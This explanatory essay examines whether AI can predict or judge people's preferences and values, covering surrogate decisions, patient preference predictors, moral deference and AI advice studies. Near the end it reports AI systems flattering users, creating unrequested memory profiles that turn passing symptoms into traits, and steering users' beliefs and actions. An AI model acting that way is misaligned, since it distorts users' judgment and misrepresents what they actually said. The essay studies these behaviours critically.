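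Such a contest would be easy to run. Suppose a clinic asks 100 patients with back problems whether they will still be doing their exercises in six weeks. Ninety say yes and ten say no. Six weeks later, 48 of the 90 are still exercising and 8 of the 10 have stopped, so 56 patients predicted correctly. An AI that spotted likely dropouts from missed appointments might be right about 70, which would make it the better forecaster.

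The patients' forecasts would still be useful, since those who said no were right 8 times out of 10, while those who said yes were right only 53% of the time. The clinic should give the AI both the appointments and the answers. If the AI then predicts that the woman will stop, the clinic can offer her help.

### Patients who cannot speak

Prediction is hardest to avoid when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. Doctors in many countries then turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard ethicists call substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors should act accordingly. More accurate predictions help answer the factual question but don't support the moral claim.

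Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them). In each study, patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a long coma, and surrogates predicted their answers. The predictions were correct about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and doctors did worse than either.

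A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found that surrogates had a median accuracy of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. Some of the errors may be the patients' own slips, but this can't explain many of them. If patients gave their settled answer 90% of the time, a surrogate who matched 68% of their stated answers would match about 72% of their settled ones.

The two reviews differ on whether discussing treatment wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that it did not. The dementia review includes a 1994 study that linked earlier discussion to much better predictions, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. Both studies are small (50 and 60 pairs), but given their results it would be rash to tell families that talking is pointless.

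Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a crude rule. It predicts that every patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that no patient wants it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates, despite decades of marriage or kinship, were right 78.4% of the time.

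The rule and the relatives may be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose a surrogate and a predictor are each right 70% of the time and err independently. They will agree on 58% of patients, and when they agree they will be right 84% of the time. When they disagree, neither deserves more trust. Both probably lean towards what most people want, so the gain from combining them would be smaller. Still, combining them is a better use for a predictor than replacing the family, and it is the most modest of three uses that Shalowitz and colleagues describe. The others are to let the prediction decide, or to let people choose in advance between a relative and a predictor.

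### Tests of preference predictors

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a full patient preference predictor that would use surveys to estimate what people with a patient's characteristics usually want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggested going further by training a language model on material about the individual patient.

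A few early tests had been done by late 2026. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. One used demographics, another used facts likely to be in a medical record, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether a person would want resuscitation more accurately than the person's partner did. The best accuracy was 70.6%, about the same as that of surrogates in earlier studies.

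Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, asked GPT-4 to predict choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. It was right 70.5% of the time after seeing 28 earlier choices, but 53% of the time after seeing five, barely better than a coin toss. The 50 "patients" were synthetic, although the researchers built them from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, so these results are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would predict a real patient's choices.

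*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study, found much higher agreement. Fifteen people aged 40 or over trained an AI agent to decide about resuscitation for them in five imagined situations, and its decisions matched theirs 86.7% of the time. Fifteen people is a very small sample, and predicting someone's choice is far easier when they have just briefed the agent about resuscitation than when it must work from old emails. But six of the participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, and for a patient with no surrogate, the alternative to the prediction is a stranger's guess. Some participants were willing to have an AI proxy provided that a human signed off on its decisions.

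### Objections and replies

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer many objections to personalised predictors. One is that language models are too unreliable for life-and-death decisions, since rewording a question can change the answer. They reply that human judgment also shifts with wording, and that only experiments can show which is worse. That is fair, but it supports building and testing predictors rather than using them. If rewording a question changes a predictor's answer, the predictor should report that it has no answer.

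A harder problem is that nobody can check the prediction with the patient. The patient can't answer and may die because of the decision. If they recover, the illness may have changed them. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives' predictions have the same problem. They propose comparing all methods on people who can still answer, ideally including some who are close to losing that ability.

This makes the comparison fair without making it realistic, because people may want something different once they are ill. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. If that many reversed the one answer that mattered, even a perfect record of what they had said earlier would be right only 70% of the time. (The same article says that surrogates do no better than chance, which is hard to square with 68%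 on mostly yes-or-no questions.)

Starke and Jox argued that a language model can't grasp the personal reasoning behind a patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "grasp" means, and note that Starke and Jox later developed the Swiss predictor. A prediction can be right even if the model doesn't grasp that reasoning. But a daughter who must consent to switching off her parent's ventilator needs something she can weigh against her own memories, and a bare "82% likely to refuse" gives her very little.

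Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents the objection as a dilemma. If a patient's messages contain real evidence of their wishes, people should read that evidence directly. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer based on what other people want. This is slightly too simple, because evidence can be scattered. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviews contained grounds for inferring an answer far more often than the answer itself, and no family could read twenty years of email in one night. But the dilemma suggests a better design, in which the AI finds the relevant passages, shows them to the family, and offers its own inference separately.

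Others object that satisfying someone's preferences isn't the same as respecting their autonomy, because the patient hasn't chosen anything. The objection is right when the patient is awake. When the patient is unconscious, it applies equally to a surrogate's guess, unless the patient chose the surrogate. Patients could likewise choose a predictor while they are still able to, and say which records it may read. Without such permission, the objection still largely holds. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports an Italian ethics committee's warning that digital traces and recorded conversations don't automatically count as expressed wishes. For example, a patient may have joked to a friend about preferring death to a nursing home without meaning it as an instruction to a doctor.

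Some critics fear that a predictor could harm families. It could relieve a son of the feeling that he alone decided his father's death, but it could also push him aside when he most wants to help. Shalowitz and colleagues found too little research to say whether making treatment decisions for a patient helps or harms relatives overall, and the effect depends partly on the relative.

Several of these problems become smaller if the AI makes its prediction while the person can still correct it. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues for digital tools that help people choose rather than tools that infer what they would have chosen. Ballantyne and Style, two of the commentators whom Earp and colleagues discuss, suggest that a predictor could draft someone's advance instructions for them to correct. The person's answer then replaces the prediction. A draft can mislead, given how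 readily people defended AI answers they hadn't chosen. The person should therefore answer the main questions before seeing it.

### Profiles that nobody asked for

Many people already have a machine-made description of their wishes, because ChatGPT can save short notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes, donated by people in the United States and Europe. Only 84 of the notes (4%) followed a message containing a word such as "remember" or "store". ChatGPT created the other 96% without any request that this word search could detect. Just over half the notes (52%) recorded something psychological, most often a desire.

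Dash and colleagues conclude that most notes are faithful, because 84% were directly grounded in what users had written. But they measured this by matching words, which is a lenient test. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana". The words match, but the user might have been buying a present. Another AI model judged whether the notes followed from the users' messages. It rated 77% as stating or paraphrasing the messages, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support, though some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that the model couldn't see.

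Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar pattern among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where ChatGPT had created over 95% of notes without an explicit request. They also found that ChatGPT tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits, so someone who asked about one sleepless week could be listed as an insomniac. Both studies analysed notes tied to particular messages. OpenAI has since described a background process it calls "dreaming", which combines material from many conversations and will probably make notes harder to trace to anything the user said.

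Once a note like "User likes Nirvana" is in the profile, nothing marks it as a guess. Dash and colleagues also saw signs that earlier notes may influence later ones. A preference predictor that reads the profile years later could treat an AI's old inference as the patient's own words. Designers should store the user's original sentence and its date beside every note, mark what the AI inferred, and ask the user before relying on an inference for anything important.

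### When a prediction may stand in for the person

A prediction may replace a person's answer if it meets all these conditions:

- The person can't answer in time, or has told the AI to handle questions of this kind without asking.
- The person has already formed a view that the AI could predict.
- The AI has done better than the available alternative on similar questions and similar people. For an unconscious patient the alternative may be a relative's guess. The AI should also beat the most common answer, or it is only reporting what most people want.
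- Whoever acts on the prediction can see what the person said and when, how much the AI inferred, and how often such predictions are wrong.
- Someone with the right to decide accepts the prediction and answers for the decision.
- People can reverse the decision if the prediction is wrong. If they can't, they should choose the mistake that the patient would mind less, as far as anyone can tell.

Suppose the woman agrees to her operation, and while she is under anaesthetic the surgeon sees that a second procedure might relieve more of her pain, at a higher risk of nerve damage. The AI predicts an 88% chance that she would agree. The surgeon should still wait and ask her tomorrow, even though that may mean a second operation, because the procedure isn't urgent. An AI that is sure of its prediction has little reason of its own to wait for her answer, so the hospital has to make waiting the rule.

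If she starts to bleed heavily and will die without a transfusion, the surgeon can't wait for her answer. The surgeon should look for a recorded refusal and, if there is none, give her the blood. A prediction from her shopping history that she might belong to a religion that forbids transfusions is not a refusal. If the surgeon withheld blood because of a wrong prediction, she would die without being able to correct it.

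## Value judgments and choices that the facts do not settle

Suppose an AI has given the woman with back pain accurate forecasts of everything the operation might do to her. She and her partner still have to decide whether the likely relief is worth the savings they had meant for their grandchild's education. Whether a more capable AI could tell them which matters more depends on what values are, and philosophers disagree about that.

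### What could make a moral answer true

Moral realists think moral truths hold whatever anybody thinks or feels. Their best argument is that whole societies have been wrong, as when almost everyone in some of them accepted slavery. The people who turned against it seem to have discovered something. If realists are right, morality is a little like mathematics, and a more capable reasoner could know more of it than we do. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that safety even requires machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman". People find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers, and a powerful machine that copied us would do the same on a larger scale.

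Moral realism allows an AI to be a moral authority, but the main difficulty for realism is that nobody knows how to check such an AI's answers. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a moral argument also needs true moral premises, and people test those mostly by comparing them with their other moral judgments. If a superhuman system's answer was that promises to the dead don't count, we couldn't easily tell whether that was true.

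Other philosophers compare values to colours. A tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight, and on this view cruelty is wrong because people disapprove of it when they are calm, informed and impartial. This explains why moral judgments move people to act, which is puzzling if moral facts do not depend on human reactions. But defenders have to say whose reactions count, and under what conditions. If good conditions are defined as those in which people react correctly, the theory is circular. If they are defined another way, a population that calmly approved of cruelty would make cruelty right.

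A third group holds that moral rules are the ones people would agree to live by. That explains why we owe a justification to anyone a rule harms, including a minority that always loses the vote. But real people seldom agree, and some agree only because they have no alternative. So most defenders appeal to what people would agree to under fair conditions.

If values depend on human responses or agreement, people help determine what is valuable, but they may not be the best judges of it. An AI might predict better than any individual what people would approve of on reflection or agree to in a fair negotiation. Similarly, a measure of pain built from many people's reports can sometimes correct one person's report. On these views, however, an AI could never discover that everyone's considered and fair judgment is mistaken. This gives humanity as a whole lasting authority over moral questions,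 but gives individuals little authority over what is right for others.

### Taking moral views on trust

Even if an AI were the better moral judge, people might have reasons not to simply adopt its views. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat. It is fine to ask a friend whether animals can suffer and to listen to the friend's arguments, but many people find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong purely because a friend says so.

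McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, presents the oddity of deferring to others on moral questions as a problem for moral realists. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates the problem with Luc, who asks a geography expert where Tartu is and believes, on the expert's word alone, that it is in Estonia. Nobody finds that suspicious. If there are moral facts that some people know better than others, believing a moral expert should be just as ordinary.

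A realist can reply that moral experts are hard to identify because nobody accredits them and they disagree with each other. Hills thinks this only partly explains why people refuse to defer to them. Those who refuse often think "I ought to work this out for myself", although their own reliability is no easier to establish than an expert's.

Hills's own explanation is that a bare verdict doesn't give people moral understanding, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong. Someone with moral understanding can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and work out the answer in a similar case. This takes practice. Suppose an AI tells a nurse that a dying patient should hear the truth, and the nurse obeys without seeing why. If the patient then asks whether to tell her young children, the nurse has to go back to the AI. Hills adds that an action based on a bare verdict lacks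 moral worth, because the person isn't acting for the reasons that make it right.

The philosopher Robert Howell worries about the character of people who take a moral view on trust. They may lack the feelings and motives that normally come with it, so their belief is disconnected from the rest of their outlook. Hills replies that the feelings can come later, and that someone who can "just see" that helping the needy is right can also fail to care much.

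In *Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Suppose a manager must decide whether dismissing an employee would be unjust. The manager judges 70% of such cases correctly and an adviser 90%. A manager who doesn't defer triples the risk of error, from 10% to 30%, and the employee may be harmed so that the manager can learn to make moral judgments. Enoch concludes that deference is sometimes required and even admirable. Enoch suggests that it still makes people uneasy because emotions such as guilt respond to particular features of an act, like the humiliation it caused, and a bare verdict leaves those out.

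The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hills accepts that people with poor or biased judgment may do better to do as they are told. The philosopher Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, allows that deferring may almost always be right when the alternative is a serious risk of acting wrongly, although reaching the same knowledge unaided would have been better.

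Enoch's argument is more convincing about what to do when someone else will suffer from a mistake. Hills is right that something is still missing after the manager defers, so the manager should follow the better adviser now and ask for the reasons later. Habitual deference is riskier, because people who stop practising moral judgment will probably get worse at noticing bad advice. Lange similarly argues that, for expertise in general, people who weigh an AI's output as one reason among others are less likely to lose their skills.

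But the manager's case for deferring depends on the 90% figure. To produce such a figure for an AI, somebody would have to score its moral advice against the right answers.

### Why high ratings do not show moral expertise

Researchers have mostly asked people what they think of AI moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred GPT-4's to those of university students. In 2025 Dillion and colleagues reported that people rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* ethics column.

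In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas from the same column and included raters with more relevant experience. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style. Laypeople, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When raters had to choose between them without knowing the source, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

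A second experiment, with 642 people, showed how much the label matters:

| What people knew when they chose | Share of choices that favoured AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, with no advice shown | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice and who wrote each | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the authors hidden | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret, because the question also changed. People who saw no advice said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. The last two rows are a fair comparison because the advice was identical, so the seven-point difference between them came from the label.

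Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar bias with much older models. Participants agreed less with judgments they believed an AI had written, whether or not it had. In the military field study *Robots in the moral loop*, one participant said, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". A cadet or officer who says this may be reacting to the source rather than the advice. But distrust doesn't always protect people from influence. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett, participants trusted human advisers more but found language models equally persuasive on everyday dilemmas.

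Raters can also favor an answer because it is well written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this criticism of the study by Aharoni and colleagues, which compared GPT-4 with undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues reduced the problem by matching Appiah's style, but they acknowledge that their raters judged substance and delivery together. Even if every answer were equally well written, approval from people who need moral advice couldn't establish that the advice was good, because they are often unsure what good advice would be. The experts' approval is better evidence, but it shows only that the advice is respectable, not that it is more reliable than the experts' own.

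Consistency in moral judgment is easier to test than correctness, and AI models have not been very consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were wrong. They had an AI rewrite the posts without changing the moral conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided who was at fault.

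Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is about as often as the models disagreed with themselves when nothing was edited. Changing the point of view, such as to the third person, altered 24.3%. If the point of view makes no moral difference, at least one verdict in each altered pair must be wrong, so the models were wrong at least 12% of the time across the two versions. The format of the request mattered even more. The researchers asked for the verdict before the explanation, after it, or in no particular format, among other variations. In a comparison of three formats, a model gave the same verdict in all three only 35.7% of the time.

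Newer models may be more consistent. But testing for consistency can only expose a bad adviser, not identify a good one, because a system that blamed the narrator every time would be perfectly consistent and useless. Actual models also make some errors consistently. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that preferred inaction more strongly than people do, and whose answers to yes-or-no questions had a systematic bias that people's lacked.

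A better test would check whether an AI's reasons survive scrutiny. An ethics committee could write down its verdict on a real case, read the AI's argument and the best reply to it, and vote again a month later. If members often changed their minds and stood by the change, they would have evidence that the AI can identify considerations they miss. This test would still rely on human judgment, but it would be much more demanding than a rating out of seven.

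### When neither option is better

Some choices stay difficult even with excellent advice. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives the example of someone choosing between becoming a doctor to help people and becoming a philosopher to pursue truth. Neither career seems better, so we might conclude that they are equally good.

The philosopher Ruth Chang uses a simple test to show that this may be a mistake. She improves one option slightly, say by adding £500 a year to the doctor's salary. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would make medicine the better choice. Most people would still be torn, so the careers were not equal, although neither was better. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning comparable and roughly as valuable as each other, but in different ways.

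The test can't prove that two options are on a par, because ignorance produces the same result. Someone who doesn't know whether medicine would make them very happy or miserable won't be swayed by £500 either, even if one career would be much better for them. Other philosophers attribute such cases to the vagueness of words like "better", or say that some values can't be compared at all. For an AI adviser, the most important distinction is between parity and ignorance, because better information can remove ignorance.

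When options are on a par, the existing reasons don't favour either. Chang thinks a person can then drift into one or commit to it. They commit by putting their will behind something the option offers, which creates a new reason to choose it. For example, someone might resolve to be a person who takes responsibility for other people's health, and so make medicine the better choice for them. This resembles the view that some attitudes are commitments rather than discoveries.

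Villiger concludes that an AI can help a person make a choice that the facts don't settle, but can't make it for them. Talking with the AI may lead the person to a reason of their own, or the AI may write something that they recognise as a reason and adopt. If they just do whatever it recommends, they have in effect settled the choice by a coin toss.

An AI that learns from behaviour may not detect that a choice was hard. Someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, as if they had always preferred it, so the AI could record a fixed preference and stop offering football. Someone who drifts may switch between the two, as if they didn't care. Villiger suggests programming the AI to flag a possible hard choice when the values at stake differ in kind, neither clearly outweighs the other, and the data fit several explanations.

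Villiger's main claim is almost true by definition, since an AI can't find the better option when there isn't one. It is much less certain how often neither option is better. Many people who agonise over a career have never worked a night shift or marked a pile of essays, and good forecasts might help them decide. An adviser should therefore supply the facts and then repeat Chang's test. If a small improvement to one option still makes no difference to someone who is well informed and has had time to think, parity becomes a more plausible explanation.

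### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes choices that people can't evaluate beforehand because the experience will change them. Becoming a parent is the usual example. According to Paul, people can learn what parenthood is like for them only by becoming parents, which may also change what they care about. Someone who loves parties may come to prefer staying home with a board game. Major medical decisions can be like this too.

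Villiger doubts that an AI could predict how much someone would value an experience such as parenthood by learning from people who have made that choice, even millions of them. Their numerical ratings would have no common scale, and verbal ratings such as "rather liked" may mean different things to different people. Villiger also objects that a personalised prediction still relies on a generalisation. An AI could use the fact that someone watches many baby videos to predict whether they would enjoy parenthood, but only by assuming that people who watch such videos tend to enjoy being parents. The prediction therefore reflects the values of similar people. If the AI uses only the person's own history, it has nothing about parenthood to learn from.

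This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are useless. Patients sensibly choose drugs based on how similar people responded, and Villiger accepts that rational choices can rest on approximate beliefs. If an AI had accurately predicted how satisfied thousands of new parents would be, a prospective parent would be unwise to ignore its forecast just because it was based on other people.

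Villiger has a better argument, which applies even if the forecasts are perfect. Suppose we could score parenthood and remaining childless on one scale. By a person's present values, parenthood scores 4 and remaining childless scores 6. By the values they would have as a parent, the scores are 8 and 5. Let *w* be the weight they give to their future values, from 0 to 1. Parenthood then scores 4 + 4*w* and remaining childless scores 6 − *w*, so parenthood scores higher only if *w* is above 0.4. The AI has supplied all four scores, but they don't determine what *w* should be.

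But the weight *w* matters only when present and future values conflict. If someone would prefer parenthood under their present values, the values they would have as a parent and the values they would have without children, then parenthood is the better choice whatever the weights are. An AI could show this from the three rankings alone, without a common scale. Villiger's conclusion that AI can't make such choices rational is therefore too strong, though it holds when the rankings conflict. They often will, because people tend to adapt to the life they have. A forecast that someone would be content either way is reassuring, but it doesn't settle which life they should choose.

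### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", a way for a very powerful AI to follow human values without copying human mistakes. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, then act on the wishes they would share.

Following the wishes a person would have if informed works well for simple errors. If a man reaches for a glass of water without knowing it is contaminated, following his informed wish means stopping him. The approach also fits the view that values depend on human responses under good conditions. But it makes the AI the expert on what the answer is, even though people remain the source of that answer.

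The main objection is that there may be no single answer to find. Suppose someone undecided about assisted dying spends a year with patients who want it and then a year with disabled people who fear it. They might end up opposed, but they might have ended up in favour if the two years had been reversed. Both versions would have met the same people and heard the same arguments. If both versions improve equally on the original person, then even a more capable AI could not discover which one shows what the person really wants, because there is no fact about it.

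The AI could still choose between them, but it would be making a decision, not discovering the right answer. People often accept such decisions. A couple torn between two names for their baby may let a grandmother pick. There is no right name for her to know, and her authority comes from the couple's willingness to accept her choice. An AI could have the same sort of authority, but only if people gave it, and greater intelligence wouldn't entitle it to that authority.

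This objection doesn't defeat the proposal when every reasonable way of informing people leads to the same wish, as with the contaminated water. Sometimes there is also a further fact to find, such as which option would make someone happier, if happiness is what they care about. An AI could therefore model several ways of informing people and report whether they lead to the same wish. If they don't, it should describe the differences instead of averaging them. Even if they do, an informed adult may have the right to refuse.

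### Gathering a group's values

Disagreement between people raises a similar problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give ethical advice from a medical ethicist. For each case, the ethicist scored the possible responses on four duties, such as respect for autonomy, and said which was right. The program then looked for a rule that explained all the verdicts. It needed one answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

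In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public how an AI should behave. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online tool for large-scale discussion, to vote on short statements and add their own. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike and can score a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it.

For example, a statement accepted by 95% of one group and 30% of another scores about 0.29, while one accepted by 60% of both scores 0.36. If the groups are the same size, the first statement has more supporters, but the second scores higher because neither group rejects it.

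The organisers turned widely supported statements into a set of principles and trained a language model to follow them. Roughly half the ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written. In tests, the model did as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and it showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability.

These results show that public input can produce a usable model, but not that the principles are correct. A realist would say that 1,000 people can share a mistake. The method also works by leaving out what divides people. Participants fell into two main groups, which disagreed over whether an AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, so the principles didn't include that. A hospital deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed could use such a method to find out what its community agrees on, but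 it can't leave out the disagreements, so somebody with the right to decide would have to settle them.

### When AI advice may settle a value question

An AI's advice can settle a value question when people have already supplied the values and only reasoning or facts are missing. It may also be enough to stop an action that could seriously wrong someone, because a needless pause usually does less harm than the action would. In other cases, the advice can only inform the people who decide.

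| Kind of question | Example | What AI advice may do |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a standard that people have already chosen | Does this rota break the hospital's own fairness rule? | Settle it, with a right of appeal |
| A dispute that is really about facts | Everyone wants fewer infections, so would shorter visiting hours help? | Settle it, if the AI's forecasts are reliable |
| A likely serious wrong that rival moral views all condemn | Are staff about to hide a harmful mistake from a patient? | Settle that they must stop and check |
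| A moral question on which informed people disagree | Should the hospital offer assisted dying? | Inform, with the best case for each side |
| A personal choice between options on a par | Medicine or philosophy? | Inform, and say that neither may be better |
| A choice that will change the chooser | Should I become a parent? | Inform, with forecasts of how similar people fared |
| A conflict between groups | Whose clinic should close? | Inform, by showing where the groups agree |

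*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that leaving a decision about someone's life or liberty to a machine can be unjust, even if human experts agree that the machine is right. Someone facing prison, for instance, may be owed a judge who takes responsibility for the sentence. An AI could still check whether the sentence is consistent with similar cases.

One decision can also involve several of these questions. If the woman and her partner have agreed never to let their savings fall below £10,000, the AI can settle whether the operation would break that rule, but it is up to the two of them to decide whether a less painful life would justify changing it.

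## Keeping the AI from shaping the answer it asks for

Suppose an AI system tells the woman with back pain that most people like her are glad they had the operation, then asks whether she wants it. If she says yes, she may be giving her own view or repeating the AI's. If she is repeating the AI's, it has learned nothing by asking, however well placed she was to answer.

The harm from a leading question depends on why the person's answer counts. If she knows something the AI doesn't, the question may stop her from mentioning it. If her judgment partly settles what she wants, the AI has helped to settle it too, and nobody can find out what she would have preferred without its influence. She keeps her right to decide, but that right protects her much less if the AI can steer her decisions.

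### How often people hand the question over

Many people invite this influence. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of language model users regularly ask for personal advice. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked at how people phrase such requests. They distinguished requests that hand a judgment to the AI, treating it as an oracle, from requests for help in making the judgment oneself. The woman's questions can illustrate the eight roles in their typology.

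| Task | AI as oracle | AI as helper |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I keep skipping my exercises?" | Contextualizer: "Why do people skip exercises?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Am I selfish to spend our savings?" | Deliberator: "How might each of us see it?" |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I have the operation?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
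| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Tell my partner I've decided." | Editor: "Make my message kinder." |

The researchers used an AI model to sort about 68,000 public prompts. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, and the rest from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. Most prompts fitted none of the eight roles. Among those that fitted one, over 90% of requests about understanding people or judging right and wrong treated the AI as an oracle, compared with about 45% of requests about choices.

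Another 52 people donated their chat histories, containing 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.80 with date. People increasingly asked the AI to decide for them or interpret situations, and less often asked it to lay out options. Only these 52 people provide evidence of a rise up to 2026, because WildChat ends in 2024 and ThoughtTrace covers a single period. AI models also changed over those years, which may have changed how people used them.

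An oracle request isn't necessarily harmful. For example, asking an AI to write to a professor requesting an extension for illness counts as one, but it poses little threat to your values. The typology also doesn't show whether people followed the answers.

Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most common role. Asking the AI to decide was the most common role overall, but the donors ranked it fourth. After seeing their records, 35 expressed surprise, and one "felt a little gross". Asked about their AI use in general, 23 said it was more than they wanted and 25 said it was about right. Nineteen said they intended to rely less on AI as an oracle. The report they saw described oracle requests as "Tell me what to think or do", which may have made the habit sound worse. But the donors had ranked their roles before they saw the report, so it didn't cause their wrong guesses.

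### Judging whether a conversation distorted someone's values

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out whether AI conversations harm people's judgment. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. The team counts a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

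The researchers couldn't see what users really valued, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, this meant rating how far a user had handed moral judgment to Claude, on four levels:

- **None:** Claude helps the user clarify their own values.
- **Mild:** the user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion but keeps the final say.
- **Moderate:** the user regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
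- **Severe:** the user systematically hands over moral judgment, for example by saying they trust only Claude's ethical guidance.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe".

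Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates of severe potential were lower for value judgments and actions, but still above 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and health (about 5%) than in those about software (under 1%).

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had happened, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users, for example, regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. The study found no cases of distorted value judgments, but this is weak evidence that there were none. The method could detect a case only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted may see nothing to regret.

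Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people likewise rated a very flattering assistant higher for respect than an objective one (4.47 versus 3.66 out of 5). A hospital therefore can't use patients' satisfaction with an AI to show that the AI didn't influence their judgment.

### What flattery does to people's views

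"Sycophancy" is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an assistant that either flattered them or didn't. People who had talked to the flattering assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, and they trusted the assistant more.

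Flattery may work partly by leaving things out. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the flattering assistant was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

Everyone in this experiment talked to one of the two assistants, so some of the difference may come from the second assistant making people less sure of themselves. Talking to an AI doesn't always harden people's views. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that ordinary AI chats narrowed the gap in certainty between people who leaned opposite ways, while more flattering chats had no clear effect.

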